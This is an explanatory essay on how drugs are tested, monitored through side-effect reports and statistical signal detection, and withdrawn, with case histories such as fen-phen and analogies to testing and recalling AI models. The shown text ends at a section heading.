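# Drug withdrawals, side-effect monitoring and the limits of recall in medicine and AI

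## Why medicines go on sale before all their harms are known

Governments control medicines through tests, approvals and later checks. Before a company may sell a drug, it must convince a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the benefits outweigh the known harms. It does not have to explain how the drug works, and sometimes nobody can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it eases pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes*, a study of the molecules that drugs act on, cites estimates that up to 18% of approved drugs lack a well-defined mechanism and 7% have no known primary target. After computer predictions and a literature search, only 13 FDA-approved drugs still had no known target, so the gap in knowledge is probably smaller than people suppose.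 But a researcher who knows which molecule a drug binds to may still be unable to predict how the drug will affect a patient's liver after two years.

Doctors prescribe such drugs anyway, mostly without disaster. That success may be due to the tests before sale, or to the power to withdraw a drug when the tests have missed a harm.

The question matters to people who work on artificial intelligence because they face a similar kind of ignorance. Developers train AI models on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers who cannot see inside a model cannot fully set limits on what it will do. In a footnote to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) compares language models to new strains of cabbage and to drugs that work for unknown reasons, because people make all of these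 things but might need decades to explain how they behave. He thinks this alone is no reason for optimism or pessimism. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, draws a more hopeful lesson. He argues that society accepts drugs that no one fully understands because "any hidden dangers would very likely have been exposed during the testing process". He concludes that companies should test opaque AI systems rigorously before marketing them, though he doubts that an FDA-style regulator would suit the technology.

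In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the government was studying an order under which companies would release some AI models only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). President Trump signed a much weaker order. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days to examine a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

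Scherer and Hassett both give the credit to testing. Whether they are right depends on how many people take a drug before approval and for how long.

### From the laboratory to the market, and sometimes back

Researchers first test a new drug's safety in laboratory dishes and in animals. They must find out whether the drug could cause serious harm before they give it to a person, and the FDA sets rules for how they run these studies, according to Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida.

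Trials in people then follow in three phases. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people over several months, according to a summary by the University of North Carolina (UNC), and tests how the drug behaves in the body and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for several months to two years. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1 and about 33% from phase 2, so fewer than a quarter of the drugs that enter human testing reach phase 3. Companies drop some drugs because of side effects, but they also drop drugs that don't work or wouldn't be profitable.

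If the regulator judges the balance of benefit and harm to be good enough, it approves the drug, and the number of people taking it can grow from a few thousand to millions. From then on, companies and regulators collect and analyse evidence of harm and act on it, a practice called pharmacovigilance. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse reaction is one that someone judges or suspects the drug to have caused. If a patient on a new antidepressant breaks a leg, that is an adverse event; it becomes a suspected adverse reaction if the doctor thinks the drug made the patient dizzy. A recently revised international guideline standardises both terms, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

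A doctor, patient or company that suspects an adverse reaction can send in a report, which is called spontaneous because it isn't collected as part of a planned study. Many countries built systems for such reports after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. When evidence for a new link between a drug and a harm becomes strong enough to investigate, specialists call it a signal.

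*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists several responses that are then possible: new warnings on the label, a new contraindication (a group of patients who should not take the drug), a direct letter to health professionals and, in the most serious cases, withdrawal. Withdrawal means ending the sale of a drug because of its harms or its lack of benefit. Strictly, a recall retrieves stock that a company has already distributed, though people often use the word for withdrawal too.

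Regulators also change the tests for new drugs based on what they learn from earlier ones. If a drug turns out to damage the heart after a year, companies developing chemically similar drugs can expect to run longer trials.

### What a trial with no bad outcomes can rule out

Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. The drug may never cause liver failure, or it may cause it in one person in 5,000 and the trials were too small to include a case. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

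Let p be the true chance that the drug causes liver failure in any one patient. Each patient then escapes with probability 1 − p, and if the patients are independent of one another, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

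p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If no case appears among n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3 divided by n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. They credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

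| Patients, none with the harm | Highest rate still plausible | Cases at that rate among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1,000 |

The right-hand column shows an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. Doubling the size of a trial only halves that limit, so ruling out rare harms takes very large trials. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is about an 86% chance that no case will occur in a trial programme with 1,500 patients, and a 74% chance with 3,000. Among a million users, the drug would cause about 100 cases. Even if a case occurs during a trial, the investigators may reasonably attribute a single liver failure to chance.

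So Scherer's "very likely" holds for common harms that appear quickly, but it is wrong for a harm that affects one in 10,000 patients, which the trials will probably miss.

### How many people regulators ask for

Regulators know this arithmetic, and they have written it into their standards. The main one is ICH E1, a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules. It covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) gives the text, which expects:

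- about 1,500 people in total to have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly
- 300 to 600 of them to have taken it for six months
- 100 of them to have taken it for a year.

The one-year figure follows from the rule of three. If 100 patients go a year without a serious event, the guideline treats this as reasonable assurance that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%. The six-month group is meant to detect delayed events with a frequency of about 0.5% to 5%, on the grounds that most adverse reactions first appear within a few months. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

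These numbers are more than thirty years old and still apply. PMDA (2026), a status table dated 30 July from Japan's medicines regulator, lists E1 as in force and shows no revision under way. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page also lists it as the current version.

Japan could accept as few as 500 patients, and the stated reason is that it required companies to carry out surveillance after the drug went on sale. If none of 500 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.6% on its rate, three times the ceiling for 1,500 patients. Europe let companies submit the one-year data after approval, whereas the United States and Japan wanted them before. In both cases regulators accepted weaker evidence before sale because they expected more afterwards. That is sensible only if they can act on the later evidence, and a regulator that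 could never withdraw a drug would need far larger trials.

Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would normally accept one pivotal trial, meaning a main trial designed to support approval, together with confirming evidence such as animal studies or data on similar drugs. The previous default of two dated from the 1960s, although BioPharma Dive noted that many recent drugs had already reached the market with one. The change mainly concerns proof of benefit and does not alter the headcounts in E1, but it could still affect safety. If a company that would once have given a drug to 1,500 people in each of two trials now runs only one of them, the highest likely rate of a harm that testing missed rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500. Doubling the size of the single trial would keep that rate at one in 1,000.

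### Harms that a larger headcount may not reveal

The rule of three overstates how well trials detect harms, because it assumes that every patient had a fair chance of developing the harm and that someone would have recognised it. Bouvy, Huinink and De Bruin (2016) point out in *Benefit-risk reassessment of medicines* that companies usually study limited and selected groups of patients, in trials designed to establish that a drug works, not that it is safe.

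Slow harms are the clearest example. For a reaction that takes a year to develop, the n in the formula is the number of people who took the drug for a year, which under E1 may be 100 out of 1,500. For a slower reaction, n may be close to zero. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, can lead to a dangerous brain infection. Bouvy and colleagues put the risk at about one in 1,000 after more than two years of use. In 2010, four years after approving the drug, European regulators reassessed it because of this risk and kept it on sale under changed conditions.

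Trials can also miss harms to the kinds of patients they leave out. Investigators often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, but once a drug is on sale, doctors will prescribe it to people unlike those who tested it. An international guideline on including pregnant and breastfeeding women in trials was still a draft in the PMDA's July 2026 table.

Even fewer trial patients take the new drug in combination with any particular other drug. Suppose that 4% of 1,500 trial patients also take a particular blood thinner. If none of those 60 people is harmed, the rule of three excludes only rates of harm above 5%. Most of the hundreds of other drugs that patients might be taking have even fewer users in the trial.

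A small increase in a common disease is perhaps the hardest harm to detect. If a drug raises patients' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%, a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo should produce about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, and the trial has only about a one-in-four chance of reaching a statistically significant result. To raise that to four in five, the company would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group. If a million such patients took the drug, they would have 5,000 additional heart attacks a year, but individual doctors would have little reason to suspect the drug because they regularly see heart attacks in patients like these.

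E1 addresses several of these problems. It calls for larger or longer studies where animal data or related drugs suggest a late harm, or where a drug might add to an already common illness. It also allows for larger studies where the benefit is small or where healthy people will take the drug as a preventive. But the provisions for late harms and common illnesses offer little protection against harms that nobody suspected in advance.

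### What a withdrawal can achieve

When an unexpected harm emerges after approval, ending sales can do up to three things. It can stop supply, so no one new starts taking the drug. It can end exposure, so the drug no longer acts on people who were already taking it. And it can allow harm to reverse, where the body or later treatment can repair the damage.

Banning a drug's sale does not immediately end exposure to it or undo the harm it has caused. If a regulator banned the common painkiller ibuprofen tomorrow, pharmacies would stop selling it, but people would go on taking it for a while because millions of households have some in a cupboard and a recall would retrieve little of it. Once a person stopped taking the tablets, the drug would leave the body within about a day. A stomach ulcer it had caused would usually heal with treatment, but the ban would come too late for a patient who had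 already died of a bleeding ulcer.

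## How reports of side effects become a warning

### Thalidomide and the systems that followed it

A regulator can withdraw a drug only after somebody has noticed the harm, and with thalidomide that took about four years. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon also prescribed it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), sellers in 46 countries advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The best known is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arm are short or missing.

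In 1961 two doctors working independently, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, identified thalidomide as the cause of the malformations. McBride presented his evidence in a letter to *The Lancet*. About 1.5% of babies normally had malformations, but he saw them in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug in pregnancy (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018, *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). At those rates, a doctor who had delivered 20 exposed babies would expect about four to have malformations, whereas most likely none would have had them without the drug.

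The effect was large enough for one attentive doctor to notice, which makes the delay more striking. Reports of malformed babies had surfaced earlier, but people either missed the link to the drug or denied it. A doctor who suspected a drug usually had to write to a journal and hope that others had seen the same thing.

After the withdrawals of thalidomide in 1961 and 1962, the wave of malformations ended. The United States had largely escaped it because Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, doubted the drug's safety and did not approve it. Thalidomide later returned as a treatment for complications of leprosy and for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant. In Brazil, where some leprosy patients shared their tablets, more children have been born with the same injuries.

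Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, named after the reporting form, in 1964. Four years later ten countries joined a World Health Organization (WHO) programme to pool their reports. Doctors could use these systems to report suspected side effects, and regulators could see when other doctors suspected the same ones.

### The databases in 2026

The WHO programme's database of side-effect reports, VigiBase, is the largest in the world. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains it, and more than 160 countries belong to the programme. VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). About 40% of them arrived in the last five years, partly because of the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns.

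The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the European Union's own database, EudraVigilance, which dates from 2001. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database held 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025. There are more reports than cases because each follow-up message about a patient counts as another report.

The United States rebuilt its reporting system in 2026. Until March, reports on medicines went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which held 26.3 million, while vaccines, medical devices and other products had separate databases. On 11 March the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace FAERS and six other databases. The FDA says the seven together received about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report. The agency now publishes reports in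 real time instead of quarterly.

The FDA planned to bring the remaining products, including medical devices, into AEMS by the end of May 2026, but in July it still described AEMS as a system it was "implementing". The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that companies have the same duties to report as before, but outsiders can now search and chart the data much more easily, and may misread them. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, said the FDA had not made clear how it would check the credibility of reports that it publishes in real time.

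### One report, from the hospital to the database

Suppose the drug from the earlier example, which 1,500 people took in trials without a single liver failure, does cause liver failure in one user in 10,000. It is now on sale as an arthritis tablet. A 58-year-old woman who started taking it six weeks ago arrives at a hospital with a failing liver, confused and with yellow skin.

Someone must first suspect the new drug. A doctor will probably consider viruses, alcohol and paracetamol first, and may stop there. A doctor who does suspect the drug can report it without proof. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks people to report even when it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible.

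The doctor can send the report to the national regulator or the manufacturer, and the patient or her family can report too. In the European Union, a company that learns of a serious case has 15 days to report it. A good report gives the patient's age and sex, her other medicines and illnesses, the dates she started and stopped the drug, and what happened afterwards.

Next someone translates the doctor's words into standard terms, so that a computer can count similar reports together. Regulators share a dictionary called MedDRA, which arranges medical terms in five levels, from the very specific to whole organ systems. Panajotovikj and Mestres found more than 24,000 of its "preferred terms", the level that analysts usually count, in four large databases. Terms this specific can split up similar cases. If coders enter three patients under "hepatic failure" and three under "acute hepatic failure",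 one cluster of six becomes two clusters of three, which are easier to overlook.

Software then looks for duplicates, because the hospital, the family and the manufacturer may all have reported the same woman's case. Panajotovikj and Mestres compared reports on details such as drug, event, age, sex and region, and allowed for small differences like a one-letter typo. This reduced FAERS from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. More than half of those also appeared in VigiBase, so adding the two databases together would count millions of cases twice. No method removes duplicates perfectly, and one that is too aggressive discards reports about different patients who resemble each other.

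### Comparing one drug with all the others

Nobody can read millions of reports a year with equal care, so regulators use statistics to decide which to read first. The simplest methods compare how often a harm appears in reports for one drug with how often it appears in reports for all other drugs. Specialists call this disproportionality analysis.

Suppose a million people take the arthritis tablet and about 100 of them suffer liver failure, but only six of those cases reach the database. The regulator also has 1,194 reports of other problems with the tablet, and two million reports about other drugs.

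| | Liver failure | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis tablet | a = 6 | b = 1,194 | 1,200 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the tablet's reports that concern liver failure by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.5% / 0.1% = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

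ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc ≈ 5.02

The two are almost equal here because liver failure makes up a small part of all reports.

A ratio of 5 could still be a coincidence. If the tablet had nothing to do with liver failure, about 1.2 of its 1,200 reports should mention it, and the regulator has six. The chi-squared statistic measures how surprising that gap is. With N for the total number of reports, and with Yates's correction, which makes the test more cautious when counts are small, it is

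χ² = N (|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 15.4

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed a threshold that many analysts still use: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three cases. Chance alone produces a chi-squared above 3.84 about one time in 20, so the second condition is close to the usual standard of statistical significance. The tablet meets all three conditions.

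Evans and colleagues tried the rule on Yellow Card reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 pairs of drug and reaction that met it. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the illness under treatment. The remaining 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further investigation. It is encouraging that most of the pairs were real side effects, but reviewers still had to sort through a long list to find any new ones.

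Other analysts put a confidence interval around the ratio and check whether its lower end is above 1. For the tablet, the 95% interval around the ROR runs from about 2.2 to 11.2. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that this test helps screen out chance clusters, because when there are few reports, the interval widens and its lower end falls. The guideline also warns against requiring a lower end well above 1, because a regulator could then miss reactions that a drug makes only modestly more common.

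### How Bayesian methods treat small numbers

Very rare events can produce misleadingly high ratios of observed to expected reports. If a database is expected to contain 0.01 reports linking a little-used drug to a rare nerve disease, a single report produces a ratio of 100, even though it could be a coincidence.

Bayesian methods start by assuming that most drug-event pairs are unrelated, so the ratio is probably near 1. Each report then moves the estimate away from 1. A single report moves it only part of the way, but a hundred can largely overcome the starting assumption. Statisticians call the pull towards 1 shrinkage.

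One common version adds a half to both the observed and the expected number of reports before dividing. For the nerve disease, this lowers the ratio from 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9. If there were 100 reports where one was expected, the raw ratio would also be 100, but the adjusted ratio would be 67 because the evidence is much stronger. The arthritis tablet's ratio, based on six reports where 1.2 were expected, falls from 5 to about 3.8. The information component, a measure developed for VigiBase, is the logarithm of such an adjusted ratio, so zero means "as many reports as expected".

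A more elaborate method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to estimate how much ratios usually vary and shrinks them accordingly. EMA's guideline cites comparisons in which the choice of threshold made a large difference, but different methods performed about equally well once analysts had chosen suitable thresholds.

### From a high ratio to a decision

A high ratio is a reason to read the reports behind it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by researchers in Italy and at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, describes such analyses as a first screening that rarely supports a regulatory decision on its own. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, says a team of doctors, pharmacists and scientists assesses Yellow Card reports alongside trial data and the medical literature.

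For the arthritis tablet, reviewers would first check whether the label already mentions liver failure. Then they would read the six case histories to find out how long each patient had taken the tablet, whether a laboratory had ruled out viral hepatitis, and whether another medicine could have caused the liver failure. Improvement after a patient stops the drug, which specialists call a positive dechallenge, suggests that the drug was the cause. A relapse when the patient takes it again, a positive rechallenge, is stronger evidence, though no doctor would deliberately try this in a patient with liver failure.

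Reviewers also ask whether the drug could plausibly do such damage and whether other data support the link. Experts have not agreed on the best way to judge cause in an individual case, and careful reviewers can disagree about the same patient. Six similar histories are more persuasive than one, particularly if the patients were otherwise healthy and fell ill after about the same length of time.

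Figures from EudraVigilance give an idea of how much this process filters out. In 2025 it received 1.77 million reports about medicines already on sale, and its software generated more than 14,500 statistical summaries covering 2,799 substances. EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail for the medicines the agency monitors, while national regulators monitored the other medicines. Together they sent 60 confirmed signals to the EU's expert committee on drug safety. EMA had validated 33 of these, about one for every 36 potential signals it examined.

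Of the 60 signals, 26 led to new information for patients and doctors, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about elderly people who needed hospital care after a live vaccine against chikungunya, led to a formal EU review. None of the recorded outcomes was a withdrawal, and the system mostly produces better instructions for drugs that stay on sale.

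The FDA has a similar range of choices. Besides changing the label or ending sales, it can require a special programme to control the risk or ask for more data. Each quarter it publishes a list of potential signals, but FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean that the drug causes the harm.

### Missing users and missing reports

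Six reports of liver failure could come from 60,000 people taking a drug or from six million. Before entering the AEMS database, users must accept a notice that it cannot show how common an event is, partly because it lacks information on how many people take each product. The law firm Reed Smith expects defence lawyers to quote that notice in court.

Disproportionality analysis uses a drug's other reports as a stand-in for the missing number of users. This works only if those other reports are fairly ordinary. Suppose the arthritis tablet also causes an itchy rash, and patients send in another 4,800 reports about it. Liver failure would then account for six reports in 6,000, or 0.1%, the same as for other drugs. The PRR would fall from 5 to 1, even though the number of liver failures had not changed.

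For the same reason, these ratios are not a sound way to rank drugs by safety. A PRR of 5 does not mean that patients on the tablet are five times as likely to suffer liver failure. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* reports that studies comparing such ratios with risks measured in other ways found only a weak to moderate relationship. Even so, academic papers often present the ratios as if they were risks.

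Most suspected reactions never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, about 94% were unreported, which is why the arthritis example has six reports for 100 cases. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives a similar estimate for Britain, where perhaps 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of milder ones are reported. Neither figure is recent or precise. Much of the later research examines why reactions go unreported. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, updated an earlier review that had found underreporting was strongly linked to health professionals'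 knowledge and attitudes.

In *Towards next-generation pharmacovigilance capabilities for the UK*, Sheikh, an Oxford professor of primary care, recalls that British doctors once had to tear a yellow card out of the back of their prescribing handbook to report a side effect. They can now report more easily through a website, but reporting is still voluntary, and Sheikh thinks this makes the detection of harms slower than it should be.

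If doctors left out the same share of every kind of event, the ratios would not change, but the regulator would have to wait longer for enough cases. Uneven reporting is more harmful because it can distort the ratios, and it is common. A patient and a liver specialist will notice different things and describe them differently, and the mix of reporters varies between databases. Consumers sent in 53% of the FAERS reports that Panajotovikj and Mestres examined and physicians 25%, whereas physicians sent in more than 70% of the reports in Japan's database.

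### Publicity and masking

News coverage can create a high PRR for a harmless drug. Suppose that a million people take a drug that has no effect on the heart, and 10,000 of them have a heart attack during the year. Doctors see no reason to report these until a newspaper suggests a link, and then they report one in every hundred. The regulator now has 100 reports of heart attacks and 1,180 reports of other events. If heart attacks make up 2% of reports for other drugs, the PRR is 3.9, far above the threshold.

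Analysts can look for this by plotting the ratio over time. A jump in the week after a television programme deserves less weight than a steady rise that began before it. But a jump doesn't prove the alarm is false, since publicity also reminds doctors of genuine cases they had failed to report.

Masking has the opposite effect, hiding a true harm because another drug has so many similar reports in the database. Suppose another medicine is notorious for damaging the liver and accounts for 6,000 additional reports of liver failure. These raise the comparison share from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the arthritis tablet's PRR drops from 5 to about 1.25, though nothing about the tablet has changed. Analysts who suspect masking can leave the notorious drug out of the comparison, but they first have to know which drug it is.

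A vaccination campaign can distort comparisons in a similar way. COVID-19 vaccine reports make up about 14% of VigiBase and 58% of VAERS, the US vaccine database. If many of them mention fever, the link between fever and another product that causes it will look weaker than it is. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed all COVID-19 vaccine reports before calculating their ratios.

EMA's guideline recommends considering separate analyses for groups of reports, such as those about children or from a particular region. In large international databases, separate analyses find more true reactions and raise fewer false alarms than a single analysis of all reports. Small databases may not benefit, because each group contains too few reports.

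### Why 100 liver failures stand out and 5,000 heart attacks do not

Reporting systems work best for harms that are rare, severe and typically caused by drugs. Examples are Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, and torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A doctor who sees either will ask what drugs the patient has been taking. Few cases occur without a drug, so even a handful of reports is more than one would expect.

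A heart attack doesn't prompt that question. The drug from the earlier example raises the yearly risk of one from 1% to 1.5%. Among a million users, it causes 5,000 heart attacks a year on top of the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. Suppose that doctors report one in 500 of these 15,000 heart attacks, that the drug has 1,200 reports in total, and that heart attacks again make up 2% of reports for other drugs. The table compares this drug with the arthritis tablet.

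| Among a million users | Liver failure, arthritis tablet | Heart attacks, second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that the drug causes | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cases that would happen anyway | very few | 10,000 |
| Reports received | 6 | 30 |
| Share of the drug's 1,200 reports | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Share for all other drugs | 0.1% | 2% |
| PRR | 5 | 1.25 |
| Chi-squared | 15.4 | 1.3 |

The second drug harms 50 times as many people but fails the test, which requires a ratio of 2. More diligent reporting of heart attacks across all drugs would not help much. If doctors report the same fraction of heart attacks for this drug as for others, a drug that multiplies heart attacks by 1.5 will also multiply reports of them by about 1.5.

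A much larger database would help if analysts used the confidence interval instead. With 30 reports, the lower end of the interval is about 0.9, so the result could be due to chance. With ten times as many reports in every category, the lower end would be about 1.1 and the drug would be flagged. But many harmless drugs would also be flagged because their users already have weak hearts, as people with diabetes often do, and reviewers would have to tell these drugs from the harmful ones. For the second drug, they would need to compare people who take it with similar people who do not.

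### Searching health records directly

Researchers can make that comparison using health records and insurance claims. They identify everyone who started the drug, find similar patients who started a different treatment for the same condition, and count the heart attacks in both groups. They know how many people took each drug, and no doctor has to suspect the drug, because hospitals record heart attacks whatever the cause. The comparison needs nearly 8,000 patients in each group, which is a lot for a trial but few for a national health system.

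The FDA's version, Sentinel, can run analyses on up to 170 million patients from about 70 US health systems, according to Sheikh. It is a federated system, so the FDA sends the same analysis to each organisation instead of gathering all the patients' records in one place. This form of monitoring is called active surveillance, because the regulator looks for cases rather than waiting for reports.

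*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* cites a 2018 study by Patadia and colleagues, which found that a network of claims databases and medical records could have revealed the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks about four years before spontaneous reports did. If a drug causes 5,000 additional heart attacks a year, a four-year delay would mean 20,000 additional heart attacks. The same line of research found that health records contribute most for common conditions and spontaneous reports for rare ones, so neither can replace the other.

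The four-year figure was calculated in hindsight and probably overstates how well the method works. Researchers who already know that a painkiller caused heart attacks know which result matters. Anyone monitoring the reports in real time would have had to pick out that drug and side effect from thousands of pairs, many of which would look suspicious by chance, and then persuade a regulator to act.

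Patients in health records also differ in ways that a trial would have evened out by assigning treatments at random. If doctors give a new painkiller mainly to people with fragile stomachs, who tend to be older, its users will have more heart attacks even if the drug is harmless. Researchers can adjust only for differences that the records contain, such as age.

Health records can also clear a drug of suspicion. Small analyses had suggested that varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, might cause heart problems and psychiatric harm, and the FDA required its most prominent warning. Sheikh and colleagues then used a large British database to compare varenicline with other aids for quitting and did not find the increased risks. Smoking causes a great deal of disease, so a false alarm can also do harm by driving patients away from an effective treatment.

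So far regulators have mainly used health records to test suspicions that arose elsewhere. According to the review that cites the rofecoxib result, no known national or regional system routinely searched such records for unsuspected increases in common diseases, at least not on the scale at which regulators screen spontaneous reports. Sheikh would like Britain to build one that is "always on", using records that now cover nearly the whole population. Until such systems exist, a drug that causes a few extra heart attacks per thousand users will usually be detected only if someone already has a reason to investigate it.

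## Fenfluramine, troglitazone and rofecoxib from approval to withdrawal

Fenfluramine, a slimming drug, damaged heart valves; troglitazone, a diabetes treatment, caused liver failure; and rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, caused heart attacks. More than a million Americans took each drug before it left the US market, in 1997, 2000 and 2004 respectively. Who noticed each harm, and how, depended largely on how common that harm is among people who take no drug.

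### Fenfluramine and the white valves

In 1973 the FDA approved fenfluramine, which reduces appetite by raising levels of the chemical messenger serotonin in the brain. The approval covered short-term use of the drug on its own, according to *Valve Disease and Diet Pills*, a 1998 article for family doctors. In the 1990s doctors began to combine it with phentermine, an appetite suppressant that works differently, because lower doses of the two together seemed to work as well as either alone. The FDA never approved this combination, known as fen-phen, but in 1996 US prescriptions for the two drugs exceeded 18 million.

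Doctors already knew that fenfluramine could cause pulmonary hypertension, dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, but nobody had reported damaged heart valves.

In May 1996 Hartzell Schaff, a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, repaired a leaking heart valve in a 41-year-old woman and saw that it was glistening white. Ergotamine, an old migraine drug, can make valves look like that, but she had never taken it. She had taken the diet drugs known as fen-phen for 25 months. Schaff asked the clinic's pharmacy whether anyone had linked them to valve problems and was told no, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced by Dartmouth.

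In January 1997 a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, contacted the Mayo Clinic with the same question. Technicians performing echocardiograms (heart ultrasound scans) at his hospital had noticed unusual heart valves in 12 patients, and records showed that all of them had taken fen-phen. More cases turned up that spring, including one discovered because a former patient contacted her surgeon about new heart trouble.

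*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) described 24 women from two hospitals, with an average age of 44. Doctors had examined them about a year after they started taking fenfluramine and phentermine. Twenty had symptoms such as breathlessness, and the other four had only a new heart murmur. Eight also had newly discovered pulmonary hypertension, and five had needed heart surgery.

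Twenty-four cases without a comparison group are usually weak evidence, and the doctors acknowledged that they could not prove the drugs were responsible. But leaks this serious on the left side of the heart are rare before the age of 50, and the damage to these valves was unusual. Under the microscope, it was identical to the damage caused by ergotamine, which resembles serotonin, and by carcinoid syndrome, in which a tumour releases large amounts of serotonin into the blood. However, only one woman had had an echocardiogram before she took the drugs, and another had taken them for just a month, so some of the leaks may have existed before treatment.

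The *New England Journal of Medicine* released the findings on 8 July 1997, seven weeks before the printed issue. The FDA wrote to doctors about 33 cases, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA issues special alert for obesity drugs* (1997).

A list of cases could not show how common the damage was among users. Several clinics therefore scanned patients who had taken the drugs, whether or not they felt ill, and sent the results to the FDA. About 30% of 291 patients had abnormal valves, and most of those had no symptoms. These surveys had no comparison group either, and minor leaks are fairly common in healthy people. Still, if the drugs caused even a small part of these cases, the harm was too common for a weight-loss drug. On 15 September 1997, ten weeks after the journal's early release, the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and its purified form, dexfenfluramine, at the FDA's request,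 while phentermine stayed on sale.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that between 1.2 and 4.7 million Americans had taken the combination. Nobody knows how many of them it injured. Later studies with comparison groups found much less valve damage than the first surveys suggested, and most of it was in people who had taken the drugs for more than three months. But if fenfluramine damaged the valves of only 5% of a million long-term users, it injured 50,000 people.

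### How fenfluramine came back

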